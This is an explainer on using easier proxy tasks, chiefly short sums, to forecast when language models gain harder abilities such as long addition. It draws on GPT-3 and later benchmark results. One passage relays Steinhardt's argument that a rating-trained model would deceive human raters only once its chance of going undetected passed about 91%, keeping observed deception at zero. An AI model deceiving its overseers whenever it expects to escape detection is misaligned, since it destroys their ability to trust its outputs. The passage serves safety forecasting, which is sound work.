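# Using easier proxy tasks to forecast when AI systems gain harder abilities

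## What a proxy task is and why forecasters want one

A proxy task is an easier or different task whose score researchers use to forecast how well AI systems will later do on a harder one. The idea comes from work on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers keep building larger models and want to know in advance what the next one will be able to do.

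Forecasters usually plot the scores of existing models against model size and extend the curve. On some tasks, every existing model scores at or near zero, so there is no curve to extend. Those scores are consistent with the next model succeeding, with success coming only in a model a thousand times larger, or with no model ever succeeding. *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, similarly argues that extending past trends works better for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level than for tasks it cannot do at all.

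A proxy task is an easier task that forecasters use to try to recover a curve of gradual progress toward a harder one. For example, a forecaster who wants to know when models will add five-digit numbers might track how well today's models add two-digit numbers. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses three-digit addition in its explainer on the subject but does not pair an easy sum with a hard one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists three-digit sums and four- to five-digit sums as separate abilities that appeared in GPT-3 models of different sizes, but it does not use one to forecast the other.

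Forecasters want proxy tasks partly for safety reasons. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) list deception, help with biological weapons and writing malicious software as abilities that future models might gain without warning. Proxies can also save time and labor. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The experiment took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and run. A faster proxy would be useful there even if models already scored well above the minimum on the target task.

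### Scale, loss and emergence

Researchers measure scale, the size of a training effort, by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of training data, or computation (the number of arithmetic operations training takes). Pretraining loss is a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. It falls smoothly as scale grows, and Wei and colleagues note that researchers have traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude.

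Scores on particular tasks are less predictable. Researchers often test a model few-shot, meaning they put a few worked examples in the prompt and then ask a new question, with no further training. They score many tasks by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. On such tests, some scores stay at the level of guessing across a wide range of model scales and then climb.

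Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET points out that this wording leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, although the paper's argument depends on both. Wei and colleagues' fuller description of the curve is more useful to a forecaster. Performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above it. The emergence point is the point on the curve where the score first passes a stated threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, object that the sudden rise comes from the researcher's choice of score.

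One example in Wei and colleagues is Word in Context, a test in which the model sees the same word in two sentences and must decide whether it has the same meaning in both. GPT-3 and Chinchilla, two large models of the time, did no better than guessing even at their largest sizes, up to about 5 × 10²³ operations of training computation. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they suggested a different architecture of comparable size as a remedy. Their conclusion was reasonable given the flat results, but more scale turned out to be enough. PaLM, a model of broadly the same kind that Google later trained with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, scored above chance.

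### Target, proxy and link

The target task is the harder task on which someone wants to forecast AI systems' performance. The proxy task is the task that researchers can measure now. The link is the rule that turns a proxy score into a forecast for the target. A forecaster can derive the link from how the tasks work or fit it to data.

A useful proxy is a task on which current models already score above chance. Scores should also improve gradually with scale, since a proxy that jumps suddenly is hard to forecast for the same reason as the target. And the relationship between proxy and target scores has to hold for models beyond those used to fit it.

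The requirement on the link between proxy and target scores is the hard one to meet, and it is even harder when every model scores zero on the target, because the forecaster then has no data to fit the link to. The forecaster must derive the link from theory, borrow it from another pair of tasks, or estimate it from the first scores above zero on the target. In an invented example of the last approach, guessing earns nothing on either task, and each model uses roughly three times the training computation of the one before. The target score equals the proxy score raised to the sixth power, as if the target required six steps in a row, each as hard as one proxy question.

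| Model | Training computation (model A = 1) | Proxy score | Target score according to the link | Target score observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 3 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 10 | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| D | 30 | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| E | 100 | 70% | 12% | 5% |
| F | 300 | 80% | 26% | 6% |

A forecaster who has only models A to D sees a proxy well above chance, rising ten points a step, and a link that fits every row. The link then fails on E and F. Perhaps the target needs another skill that the proxy never tests, or perhaps the developers of the later models added exercises resembling the proxy to the training data. The forecaster cannot tell from the first four rows whether the link is sound or has one of these problems. Those rows also contain less evidence than they seem to, because two of the four target scores are zero and the other two, on a test of a hundred questions,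 total seven right answers. The result is a false alarm, in which the proxy rises and the target does not follow.

Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, warn more generally that a measure may be perfectly predictable and still fail to track the ability people care about. They are writing about finer measures of progress, but the point also applies to proxy tasks. They also ask how far a fitted curve should hold before anyone relies on it. The evaluations they review extended task-specific curves to only twice the scale used for fitting. For comparison, they cite a proposal from elsewhere in science that a power law, the kind of curve used for loss, should hold over at least a hundredfold range before scientists treat it as useful. By that standard, the link in the table would have to hold from model D to somewhere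 beyond model F, but most forecasters want to know the answer before anyone pays for model F.

### Three forecasts that people confuse

A forecaster who says that a proxy "predicts" an ability may mean that the ability will appear at all, that it will appear at a certain scale, or that models will then reach a certain level of performance. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

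With Word in Context, GPT-3's developers faced the question of whether an ability would appear. A good proxy could have helped them even without predicting a date. For instance, it could have shown that the model was getting steadily better at simpler judgments of meaning, which would have counted against the view that the architecture was at fault.

The scale at which an ability will appear is harder to predict, because it is not fixed. Wei and colleagues say that better training data may lower it. The forecast also depends on whether scale is measured in parameters or training computation. On MMLU, a collection of 57 tests in subjects from mathematics to law, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion both scored well above guessing, after similar amounts of training computation. A forecast stated in parameters could therefore be wrong by a factor of four even when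 one stated in computation was right.

Chance can also affect the scale at which an ability appears. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated), a survey, describes a 2026 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on artificial counting and addition tasks, from different random starting points. Near the size at which the ability emerged, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. If large models behave the same way, which a study of small ones cannot establish, a forecast should give a probability that the ability will appear at each scale.

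Knowing whether and at what scale an ability will emerge doesn't tell forecasters how good models will then become at it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance and the largest scored more than 20% above it. That counts as emergence, but it doesn't show whether a later model will answer nearly every question truthfully or stall halfway. By that stage, though, forecasters can extrapolate from scores on the target task itself, so a proxy is most useful earlier, when they are still trying to predict whether the ability will emerge and at what scale.

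### What a proxy task is not

Several other methods serve the same purpose, and writers sometimes use the word "proxy" for them.

A proxy task uses different questions from the target task, while a finer score keeps the same questions and changes the marking, for example by giving credit for each correct digit. Wei and colleagues tried a finer score on six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests. They measured the probability the models gave to the correct answers, and found improvement even among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. They report that this did not let them predict the scale at which the ordinary scores would rise.

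A proxy model is a small model that stands in for a large one and takes less compute. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, wanted to compare training datasets without training a large model on each. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with one billion parameters was noisy and even fell as training went on, while larger models improved steadily. They kept the same task but got a usable signal by replacing accuracy with a finer score, which measured how well the small model predicted the text of a stronger model's worked solutions.

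Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text in general, but it also carries some information about particular abilities. A survey by Berti and colleagues describes work by Du and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems began to rise once loss fell below a certain value, whatever the size of the model. But the survey also cites a case in which two models matched on perplexity, a measure derived from loss, and differed dramatically in what they could do. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, explains that someone could know exactly what loss a model will reach with ten times the computation and still not know which new tasks it will solve. A proxy task is meant to fill this gap by tying the forecast to a particular ability.

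### Where the idea came from

Wei and colleagues adapted their general notion of emergence from Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley. Steinhardt had taken it from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. In *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, Steinhardt asks how anyone could anticipate an emergent ability and offers two principles.

The first principle is that an ability is likely to emerge in future models if it would help them reach lower training loss, even if current models show little of it. Steinhardt tests this against abilities that have already emerged. It fits arithmetic, because the training text contains arithmetic. It also fits the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, because knowing the kind of task helps a model predict the next words. It fits less well with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes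 out intermediate steps before it answers.

As models grow and train on more and better data, complex heuristics tend to replace simpler ones. For example, writing out the reasoning steps helped only very large models. Small models did worse because they made mistakes in the steps, so a forecaster who tested the method just on small models would have seen it hurt performance.

Steinhardt also describes a case where an ability could stay hidden until it is nearly complete. Suppose human raters score an honest answer 6 out of 7, an unnoticed deceptive answer 6.5, and a detected one 1. If a model is trained to maximise its rating, deception raises its expected score only when 6.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 6, where *p* is the chance of going unnoticed. This requires *p* to be above about 91%. A model that could deceive raters 90% of the time would therefore not try, and its observed rate of deception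 would be zero. Steinhardt adds that success rates vary between inputs, which would make the rise in deception more gradual. Still, the case for measuring some component of the skill separately is stronger here than with addition, where a model at least attempts the sum.

Both principles concern whether an ability will appear, not at what scale. Steinhardt concedes that the first can fail even at predicting whether it will appear, because loss might level off before the ability is needed, or other abilities might lower the loss instead.

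Forecasts based on other tasks' scores came a little later. In April 2024, Anwar and colleagues suggested that predictions for one task might draw on how performance scales on others. That December, *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs* (2024) presented a procedure for doing this under the name "proxy tasks". The method selects tasks closely related to the target, uses groups of small models to check that scores on those tasks are stable, and combines the results into a forecast. In a later version of the work, Zhang, Yan and colleagues apply the method to models' use of software tools. They take their proxy scores early in training, from tasks that are not themselves emergent.

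## Two-digit and five-digit addition: what the scores show

Addition is a convenient test of the proxy idea because researchers can generate any number of sums of any length, and each sum has one right answer. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on such sums and published all the scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They wanted to show what the model could do and made no forecast. But their results cover easy and harder versions of the same task across a wide range of model sizes, so readers can check how well a forecaster could have predicted five-digit scores from scores on shorter sums.

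### How GPT-3 scored

For the two-digit test, Brown and colleagues drew both numbers at random from 0 to 99 and asked the question in words, for instance "What is 48 plus 76?" For the five-digit test, they drew from 0 to 99,999, so a "five-digit" sum can contain a shorter number, although both numbers have five digits 81% of the time. They scored the 2,000 sums in each test by exact match.

The researchers ran each test with zero, one, and fifty worked examples in the prompt, and these scores are from the runs with fifty. The smallest model had 125 million parameters, and the names of the last four models give their parameter counts in billions.

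| Model | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.00% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Medium | 4.10% | 0.45% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Large | 3.50% | 0.30% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| XL | 4.50% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2.7B | 8.90% | 0.75% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| 6.7B | 11.9% | 0.90% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| 13B | 55.5% | 8.40% | 0.40% | 0.05% |
| 175B | 100.0% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.30% |

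Most of the change comes between the last two rows. The 13-billion-parameter model got 1,110 two-digit sums right, 168 three-digit sums, eight four-digit sums and one five-digit sum. The 175-billion-parameter model got 186 five-digit sums right. Brown and colleagues had no model between these two sizes, which differ by a factor of more than 13, so we can't tell from the table whether the five-digit score jumped at some size or rose steadily.

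The low scores on two-digit addition near the top of the table are also weaker evidence of skill than they look. When both numbers are below 100, the most common total is 99, so a program that always answered 99 would score about 1%, compared with 2% for GPT-3 Small.

A model might also score well because the sums were in its training text. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit sums, in two written forms, and found 17. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggested to them that the model was attempting the calculation. They reported this search only for three-digit problems. There are a million possible three-digit questions but only 10,000 two-digit ones, so memorisation is a more plausible explanation for the two-digit score than for the three-digit one.

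### The simplest link between short and long sums

Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *q*, independently of the other digits. It then gets an *n*-digit sum right with probability *q*ⁿ. As *q* rises in equal steps, the scores change as follows.

| Chance of getting each digit right (*q*) | Two-digit score | Three-digit score | Five-digit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
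| 0.4 | 16% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The five-digit score rises by less than eight points as *q* goes from 0.2 to 0.6, then by 92 points as *q* goes from 0.6 to 1. Someone who tracked only five-digit sums would see almost no progress for the first half of the improvement and then a steep rise, even though the underlying skill grew steadily. Two-digit scores would rise noticeably throughout.

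If this formula held, two-digit addition would be close to an ideal proxy. The forecaster would not need any correct five-digit answers, because the formula follows from the structure of the task and doesn't have to be fitted to data. The forecaster would take the square root of a two-digit score to get *q*, then raise *q* to the fifth power. For example, a two-digit score of 64% gives *q* = 0.8 and a five-digit forecast of 33%. With a three-digit score, the forecaster would take the cube root instead.

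### Testing the formula on the largest model

The largest GPT-3 scored 80.4% on three-digit sums. If each digit has the same independent chance of being right, that chance is the cube root of 0.804, or about 0.93. The forecast for five-digit sums is then 0.93 to the fifth power, or about 70%, but the model scored 9.3%.

Reversing the same calculation gives a value of *q* for each observed score. If the formula were right, this value would be the same at every length.

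| Digits in each number | Observed score | Forecast from the three-digit score | Implied *q*, counting *n* digits | Implied *q*, counting the digits in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 86% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80.4% | (used for the forecast) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 25.5% | 75% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 9.3% | 70% | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The last column corrects for sums whose answers have an extra digit, such as five-digit sums with six-digit answers, which offer more chances for error. With numbers drawn the way Brown and colleagues drew them, about half of the totals have an extra digit, so the score is the average of *q*ⁿ and *q*ⁿ⁺¹. This correction raises every implied *q* a little, but *q* still declines. It also makes the forecast slightly worse, because the same three-digit score now implies a higher *q* and a five-digit score of 71%. The correction is probably too large, since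 the extra digit is always a 1 and should be easier to get right than the others.

Sampling error is far too small to matter here. With 2,000 sums, the margin of error on the three-digit score is under two points either way, which would put the five-digit forecast between 67% and 72%.

GPT-3's five-digit score was far below the formula's forecast. The more likely explanation is that the model's accuracy on each digit fell as the numbers got longer, for reasons that depend on how models add. Mistakes might also not be independent, since a missed carry might spoil two digits at once or some sums might be harder than others. But either would concentrate the mistakes in fewer sums, leaving more of the long sums fully correct and raising the five-digit score above the forecast.

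The formula's forecast was even further off for subtraction. The largest model scored 94.2% on three-digit subtraction, from which the formula predicts 92% at four digits, but the model scored 26.8%. This looks more like a method that mostly stopped working beyond three digits than a steady loss of accuracy, though four test lengths are too few to be sure.

### What a perfect two-digit score hides

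The largest model scored 100% on two-digit addition, and the formula's forecast for this model is its most confident and least accurate. A model that gets all of 2,000 sums right is very unlikely to have a true error rate above about 0.15%, so the formula predicts a five-digit score of at least 99.6%.

A score at its ceiling also no longer shows differences between models, or between ways of prompting the same model. When the prompt contained one worked example instead of fifty, the largest GPT-3's score on two-digit sums fell from 100% to 99.6%, a difference of about eight questions. Its score fell from 80.4% to 65.5% on three-digit sums, and from 9.3% to 3.45% on five-digit sums. Someone looking only at the two-digit test would have concluded that the number of examples hardly mattered. Later models that add two-digit numbers perfectly will all score 100% on that test, whether they get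 9% or 99% of five-digit sums right.

The forecast can also be badly wrong when the proxy is not saturated. With no worked examples, the largest model scored 76.9% on two-digit sums, and the formula gives a five-digit forecast of 52% from that score. The model actually scored 0.65% on five-digit sums, or 13 right answers, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 80.

### Forecasting the largest model from the smaller ones

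So far the proxy and target scores have come from the same model. A real forecaster would have had a harder job, because they would have had to predict the 175-billion-parameter model's score before it existed, using only the first seven rows of the GPT-3 table. The smaller models in those rows got one five-digit addition problem right in 14,000 attempts.

It would have been sensible to test the formula first on the 13-billion-parameter model. From that model's two-digit score of 55.5%, the formula gives 41% on three-digit sums and 23% on five-digit sums. The model actually scored 8.4% and 0.05%. The three-digit score alone was enough to show that the formula failed, without the larger model's results.

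A forecaster who used the formula anyway would have needed to forecast both the larger model's score on the proxy and the step from proxy to target. A simple way to forecast the proxy score is to draw a straight line through the results of two earlier models, plotting the log-odds of a right answer against the logarithm of the number of parameters. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and using them keeps the predicted score below 100%.) The results depend heavily on which two models the forecaster picks.

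| Models used to draw the line | Two-digit forecast | Three-digit forecast | Five-digit forecast via two digits | Five-digit forecast via three digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and 13B | 93% | 48% | 82% | 29% |
| 2.7B and 13B | 99% | 85% | 97% | 76% |
| 6.7B and 13B | almost 100% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.8% |
| **Observed in 175B** | **100.0%** | **80.4%** | **9.3%** | **9.3%** |

All three lines are accurate for two-digit sums. Their three-digit forecasts range from 48% to 99.9%, so the proxy was also hard to forecast. The middle line's forecast of 85% is close to the true three-digit score, but the formula converts it into a five-digit forecast of 76%, which is far too high. The closest of the six five-digit forecasts is 29%, about three times too high, and it is that close only because its three-digit forecast was much too low.

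Fitting the link to data works better than deriving it, but the forecast is still much too high. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the five-digit score equals the three-digit score raised to the power of about 3.1, compared with 5/3 in the derived formula. If the forecaster already knew that the larger model would score 80.4% on three digits, this fitted link would give 51% on five. The actual score was 9.3%, which would require an exponent of 10.9. The fitted exponent rests on one right answer in 2,000, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Allowing for this widens the five-digit forecast to between about 37% and 60%, which still excludes the actual score.

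Scores also depend on how many worked examples the prompt contains. More examples helped the largest model, and Brown and colleagues describe this as the general pattern. But the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with fifty, scoring 73.0% against 55.5% on two-digit sums and 15.4% against 8.4% on three-digit sums. A forecaster who used only the fifty-example scores would have underrated the smaller model's skill, but using its best scores would have made the forecast for five-digit sums even more optimistic.

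Scores on shorter sums were more useful for predicting whether a model would be able to do longer sums than for predicting how well it would do them. Two-digit scores first passed 5% in the 2.7-billion-parameter model, and three-digit scores first passed 5% in the 13-billion-parameter model. It was reasonable to expect that a bigger model would begin to solve longer sums, and it did. But the forecasts of its scores on those sums were all too high, which suggests treating the formula's result as an upper limit when forecasting scores on longer sums.

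Even that rule has exceptions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports scores by length for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much later and smaller model from Meta. The model scored 100% on one- and two-digit sums, 99.70% on three digits, 95.51% on four, 93.21% on five and 95.31% on six. The formula again overestimates the five-digit score, predicting 99.5% from the three-digit score, which is an error rate of 0.5% compared with the observed 6.8%. But it underestimates the six-digit score, predicting 92% from the five-digit score.

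Like the Chinchilla and Gopher results on MMLU, the Llama scores show the risk of stating a forecast in terms of parameter count. Brown and colleagues' model needed 175 billion parameters to reach 9.3% on five-digit sums. A later Llama model with roughly 1/22 as many parameters scored ten times as high.

### Sums hundreds of digits long

By 2025 the lengths worth testing had grown from five digits to dozens or hundreds. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes with length in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They gave each model pairs of equally long numbers to add, turned off calculators, code and web access, and scored the answers by exact match. Each prompt contained ten new sums, and they typically collected 100 sums at each length, though some Grok 4 runs had 30 or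 fewer.

They started by assuming the independent-digit formula, which they write as *e* to the power −β*N*, where *N* is the number of digits and β is a constant error rate per digit. This is the same as *q*ⁿ with *q* = *e*^(−β). The formula gives a curve that slopes down from the start, but the observed scores stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed.

To describe that shape, Hou and colleagues let the error rate grow with the length of the sum:

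accuracy = exp(−β₀ × *N* × α^(*N*−1))

Here β₀ is the error rate at the shortest length, and each added digit multiplies that rate by α. If α is 1, the equation reduces to the independent-digit formula. Across all the tasks in the study, the fitted α ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. Even a factor of 1.003 multiplies the error rate by about two and a half over 300 digits.

Hou and colleagues had 19 accuracy curves, one for each pairing of a model with a version of a task. The independent-digit formula fitted worse than their equation on every one, including all four for addition. This is strong evidence against the formula but much weaker evidence for their equation, because three other equations with the same general shape fitted about as well, and one of them fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves. The choice among these four equations had little effect on the estimated length at which accuracy falls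 to 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on addition, all four estimates were between 332 and 344 digits.

High scores on the early part of such a curve can lead a forecaster to expect too much accuracy on longer sums. Suppose a curve has a shape from the middle of the range that Hou and colleagues found, and accuracy falls to 50% at 100 digits. Accuracy at 50 digits would be 79%. From that score, the independent-digit formula forecasts 39% at 200 digits, while the curve gives less than 5%. GPT-3's scores led to the same kind of error at three and five digits.

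Hou and colleagues also tested a task with no carrying. The model had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, so each position could be worked out separately. The independent formula failed here too, which suggests that carrying is not the only reason long sums go wrong. With a 13-letter alphabet, the lengths at which accuracy fell to half compare oddly with those for addition.

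| Model | Addition: digits at 50% accuracy | Letter replacement: letters at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 344 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 244 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79 | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 55 |

Every model failed at replacing letters sooner than at addition, even though replacing letters looks easier to a person and someone choosing a proxy by intuition might well pick it. Grok 4 lasted longest on letters but had the shortest range on addition, so a forecaster who ranked the models by the letter task would have put the weakest at addition first. With only four models, though, this is a weak test of the letter task as a proxy for addition.

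The exact lengths should be read with some caution. Each prompt contains ten sums to be answered in a single reply, so a test at 344 digits requires more than 3,400 digits of answers. Models might handle longer numbers if given one sum at a time. Hou and colleagues also excluded replies they could not read as answers, up to 9% for some models, though counting those as wrong would change the lengths by at most 5%. To explain the failures, they propose a model from the physics of magnets in which mistakes at different positions influence one another, but they say the real mechanism is still unknown.

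### Different settings and different methods

A length limit also depends on how much researchers let a model reason before it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares several models with maximal reasoning and with reasoning reduced or turned off. It counts a sum as right if the first 15 significant digits match. On addition, GPT-5 scored 98.4% with maximal reasoning and 76.6% with minimal reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.0% and 82.2%. Gemini led with minimal reasoning but GPT-5 led with maximal reasoning, so the minimal-reasoning scores would have been a poor guide to which model would do better with more reasoning, even though the sums were the same.

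*AI-rithmetic* (2026) covers models from the year before, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked for a sum and told the model to write just the answer. A reply containing several numbers counted as right if any of them was right. Even with this lenient marking, most of the models still made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy dropped further as the numbers grew. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. A forecaster who chooses "adding 20-digit numbers" as a target task therefore also needs to specify whether the model may use a tool.

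*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) comes closest to identifying when scores at one length can predict scores at another. The researchers tested their formula for how accuracy should fall with length on ordinary addition of equal-length numbers. It fitted the scores of Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. The researchers suspected that Gemini Pro was using different methods for different lengths.

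To check, they wrote a prompt that forced every model to use the same method. They told the model to split each number into a list of digits, work through the list in fixed steps and write down each intermediate result. They left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering whatever method the model had already learned. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models, including Gemini Pro. The result supports the researchers' suspicion but doesn't prove it, because writing out every step changes more than the choice of method. If they are right, a short sum is a fair proxy for a long one only when the model adds both in the same way, and we can't tell whether it does from its score on short sums.

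## How models add, and why short sums can mislead about long ones

A model can get a short sum right by a method that doesn't work on a long one. The simplest is recall. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so a large model could store every answer. But there are 10 billion ordered pairs of numbers below 100,000, and a million different five-digit sums in the training text would cover only 0.01% of them. A model that relied on recall could therefore score 100% on two-digit sums and close to zero on five-digit ones.

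### Evidence for and against recall

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues report finding only 17 of the three-digit additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions from their test in GPT-3's training text. Copying those 17 answers would explain less than one point of GPT-3's 80.4% score on the additions. The search looked only for sums written with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus", so it would have missed sums set out in columns or tables. But for copying to explain the whole score, the training text would need to contain nearly a hundred times as many of the test sums as the search found.

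Recall is more plausible for some longer sums. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999. When the researchers dropped the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 gave 99999999 again, although the correct sum is 21111110. They guessed that the model remembered the first sum from the internet. But lining the two numbers up from the left instead of the right would also produce seven nines in a row, so the mistake could come from a faulty calculation.

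The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models' accuracy at arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers appear in text. This could be because models recall the answers, or because they calculate them and have had more practice with common numbers.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn a procedure for long sums instead of recalling the answers. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a very small transformer on 1.8 million five-digit sums, or 0.018% of the possible questions, and the model answered new ones with few errors. A forecaster therefore needs to find out whether a model that does well on short sums has learned such a procedure.

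### Carries and looking ahead

People usually add from the right, because each column may pass a carry to the column on its left. In 34,728 + 25,272, a carry starts in the units column and reaches the first digit.

| Column | Digits | Carry from the right | Total | Write | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 2 + 7 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
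| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 3 + 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The answer is 60,000. If the second number were one lower, at 25,271, the units would total 9, nothing would carry, and every digit of the answer would change, giving 59,999.

A language model that answers directly has to write the first digit first. In this example, 3 + 2 gives 5, or 6 if the thousands column carries. The thousands, hundreds and tens digits each total 9, so each of those columns carries only if the column to its right does. To choose correctly between 5 and 6, the model must therefore take account of the units, four columns away, before it writes anything. In a two-digit sum, the units are never more than two columns from the first digit of the answer, so two-digit sums can't show whether a model handles longer chains of carries.

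Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models decide whether to carry into a digit by looking only at the next column to the right. If the digits there total 10 or more, the model adds a carry, and if they total 8 or less, it doesn't. If they total 9, the model guesses, because the carry then depends on columns further right, which it has not taken into account.

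They predicted the rule's accuracy from the 19 possible totals of two digits, 0 to 18. The rule gives the right carry for 18 of these totals and is right half the time for the other, so it should get the first digit right 18.5/19, or 97.4%, of the time. They then tested Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, two models with about seven billion parameters that write numbers one digit at a time, on 5,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. With no worked example, Gemma got the first digit right 97.1% of the time and Mistral 94.6%. With one example, they scored 98.0% and 97.5%.

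This match is less exact than it looks, because the 19 totals are not equally likely. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits total 9, more than for any other total. If the digits are random, the rule requires a guess 10% of the time, so its accuracy should be 95%. Three of the four observed scores are clearly higher than that.

A second test gives better evidence of how the models add. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries, and measured how often the models got the first digit of the answer right.

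| Pattern | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Units carry, and the carry stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens total 9, and the units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens total 9, and the units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

The models had trouble in exactly the two cases where following the rule requires a guess, but they were right more often than the rule predicts. A model with no information about the units would average 50% across those two sets, whatever it guessed. Mistral averaged 74% and Gemma about 84%, so some information about the units must affect the first digit.

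Limited lookahead also can't explain most of GPT-3's errors on long sums. A model that followed the rule, made no other mistakes and knew that nothing carries into the units would score 95% on two-digit sums drawn the way Brown and colleagues drew them. It would score about 81% on five-digit sums, which have four columns where a total of 9 would force a guess, while two-digit sums have only one. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit sums and 9.3% on five-digit sums. It did better than the rule predicts on short sums and far worse on long ones, so longer numbers must have caused it other problems as well.

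The task also gets harder when more numbers of the same length are added at once. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, and the rule more often leaves the carry to a guess. In the same study, Llama-3-8B got 99% of sums right with two three-digit numbers but only about 60% with four. Baeumel and colleagues didn't test larger models and say it is unknown whether those look further ahead. This is a serious gap for forecasters because, if lookahead grows with scale, links fitted on small models would give forecasts that are too pessimistic.

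### How models split numbers into tokens

Language models split text into tokens rather than reading it one character at a time. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a few digits. *Language Model Behavior* notes that models with a fixed list of tokens can split large numbers in unpredictable ways.

Llama 3.1 8B splits numbers more regularly. According to *IGC* (2025), it groups digits in threes from the left, with any one or two left over at the end. So 728 is one token, while 34728 becomes two, 347 and 28. Adding 36 and 59 therefore means turning two tokens into one, while adding two five-digit numbers means turning four tokens into two, and the model has to write the first of those two before the second.

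This can make the task change abruptly at a particular length. Llama-3-8B also writes answers of up to three digits as one token, so it didn't have to write the first digit before working out the others. It got the first digit right every time on both of the hard sets that Mistral and Gemma had trouble with. Baeumel and colleagues also gave it six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. When a carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds into the thousands, accuracy dropped sharply on the thousands digit, which is the last digit of the first token. Llama-3-8B had the same kind of trouble as the other two models, but only on numbers too long for one token.

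The scores by length in *Addition in Four Movements* fit this account. Llama3-8B-Instruct's error rate rose fifteenfold from three-digit to four-digit sums, where numbers no longer fit into one token. The scores don't prove that tokens were the cause, but a forecaster who had seen only the scores for sums of up to three digits would have had no warning of the jump.

Grouping from the left creates another difficulty when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. In the sum 74728 + 45272 = 120000, the model reads 747 and 28, then 452 and 72, and has to write 120 and 000. The first token of the answer covers different place values from the first tokens of the two numbers. Writing the sum with commas, as 74,728 + 45,272, lines up the groups. The model can then work out 000 from 728 and 272, and 120 from 74, 45 and the carry.

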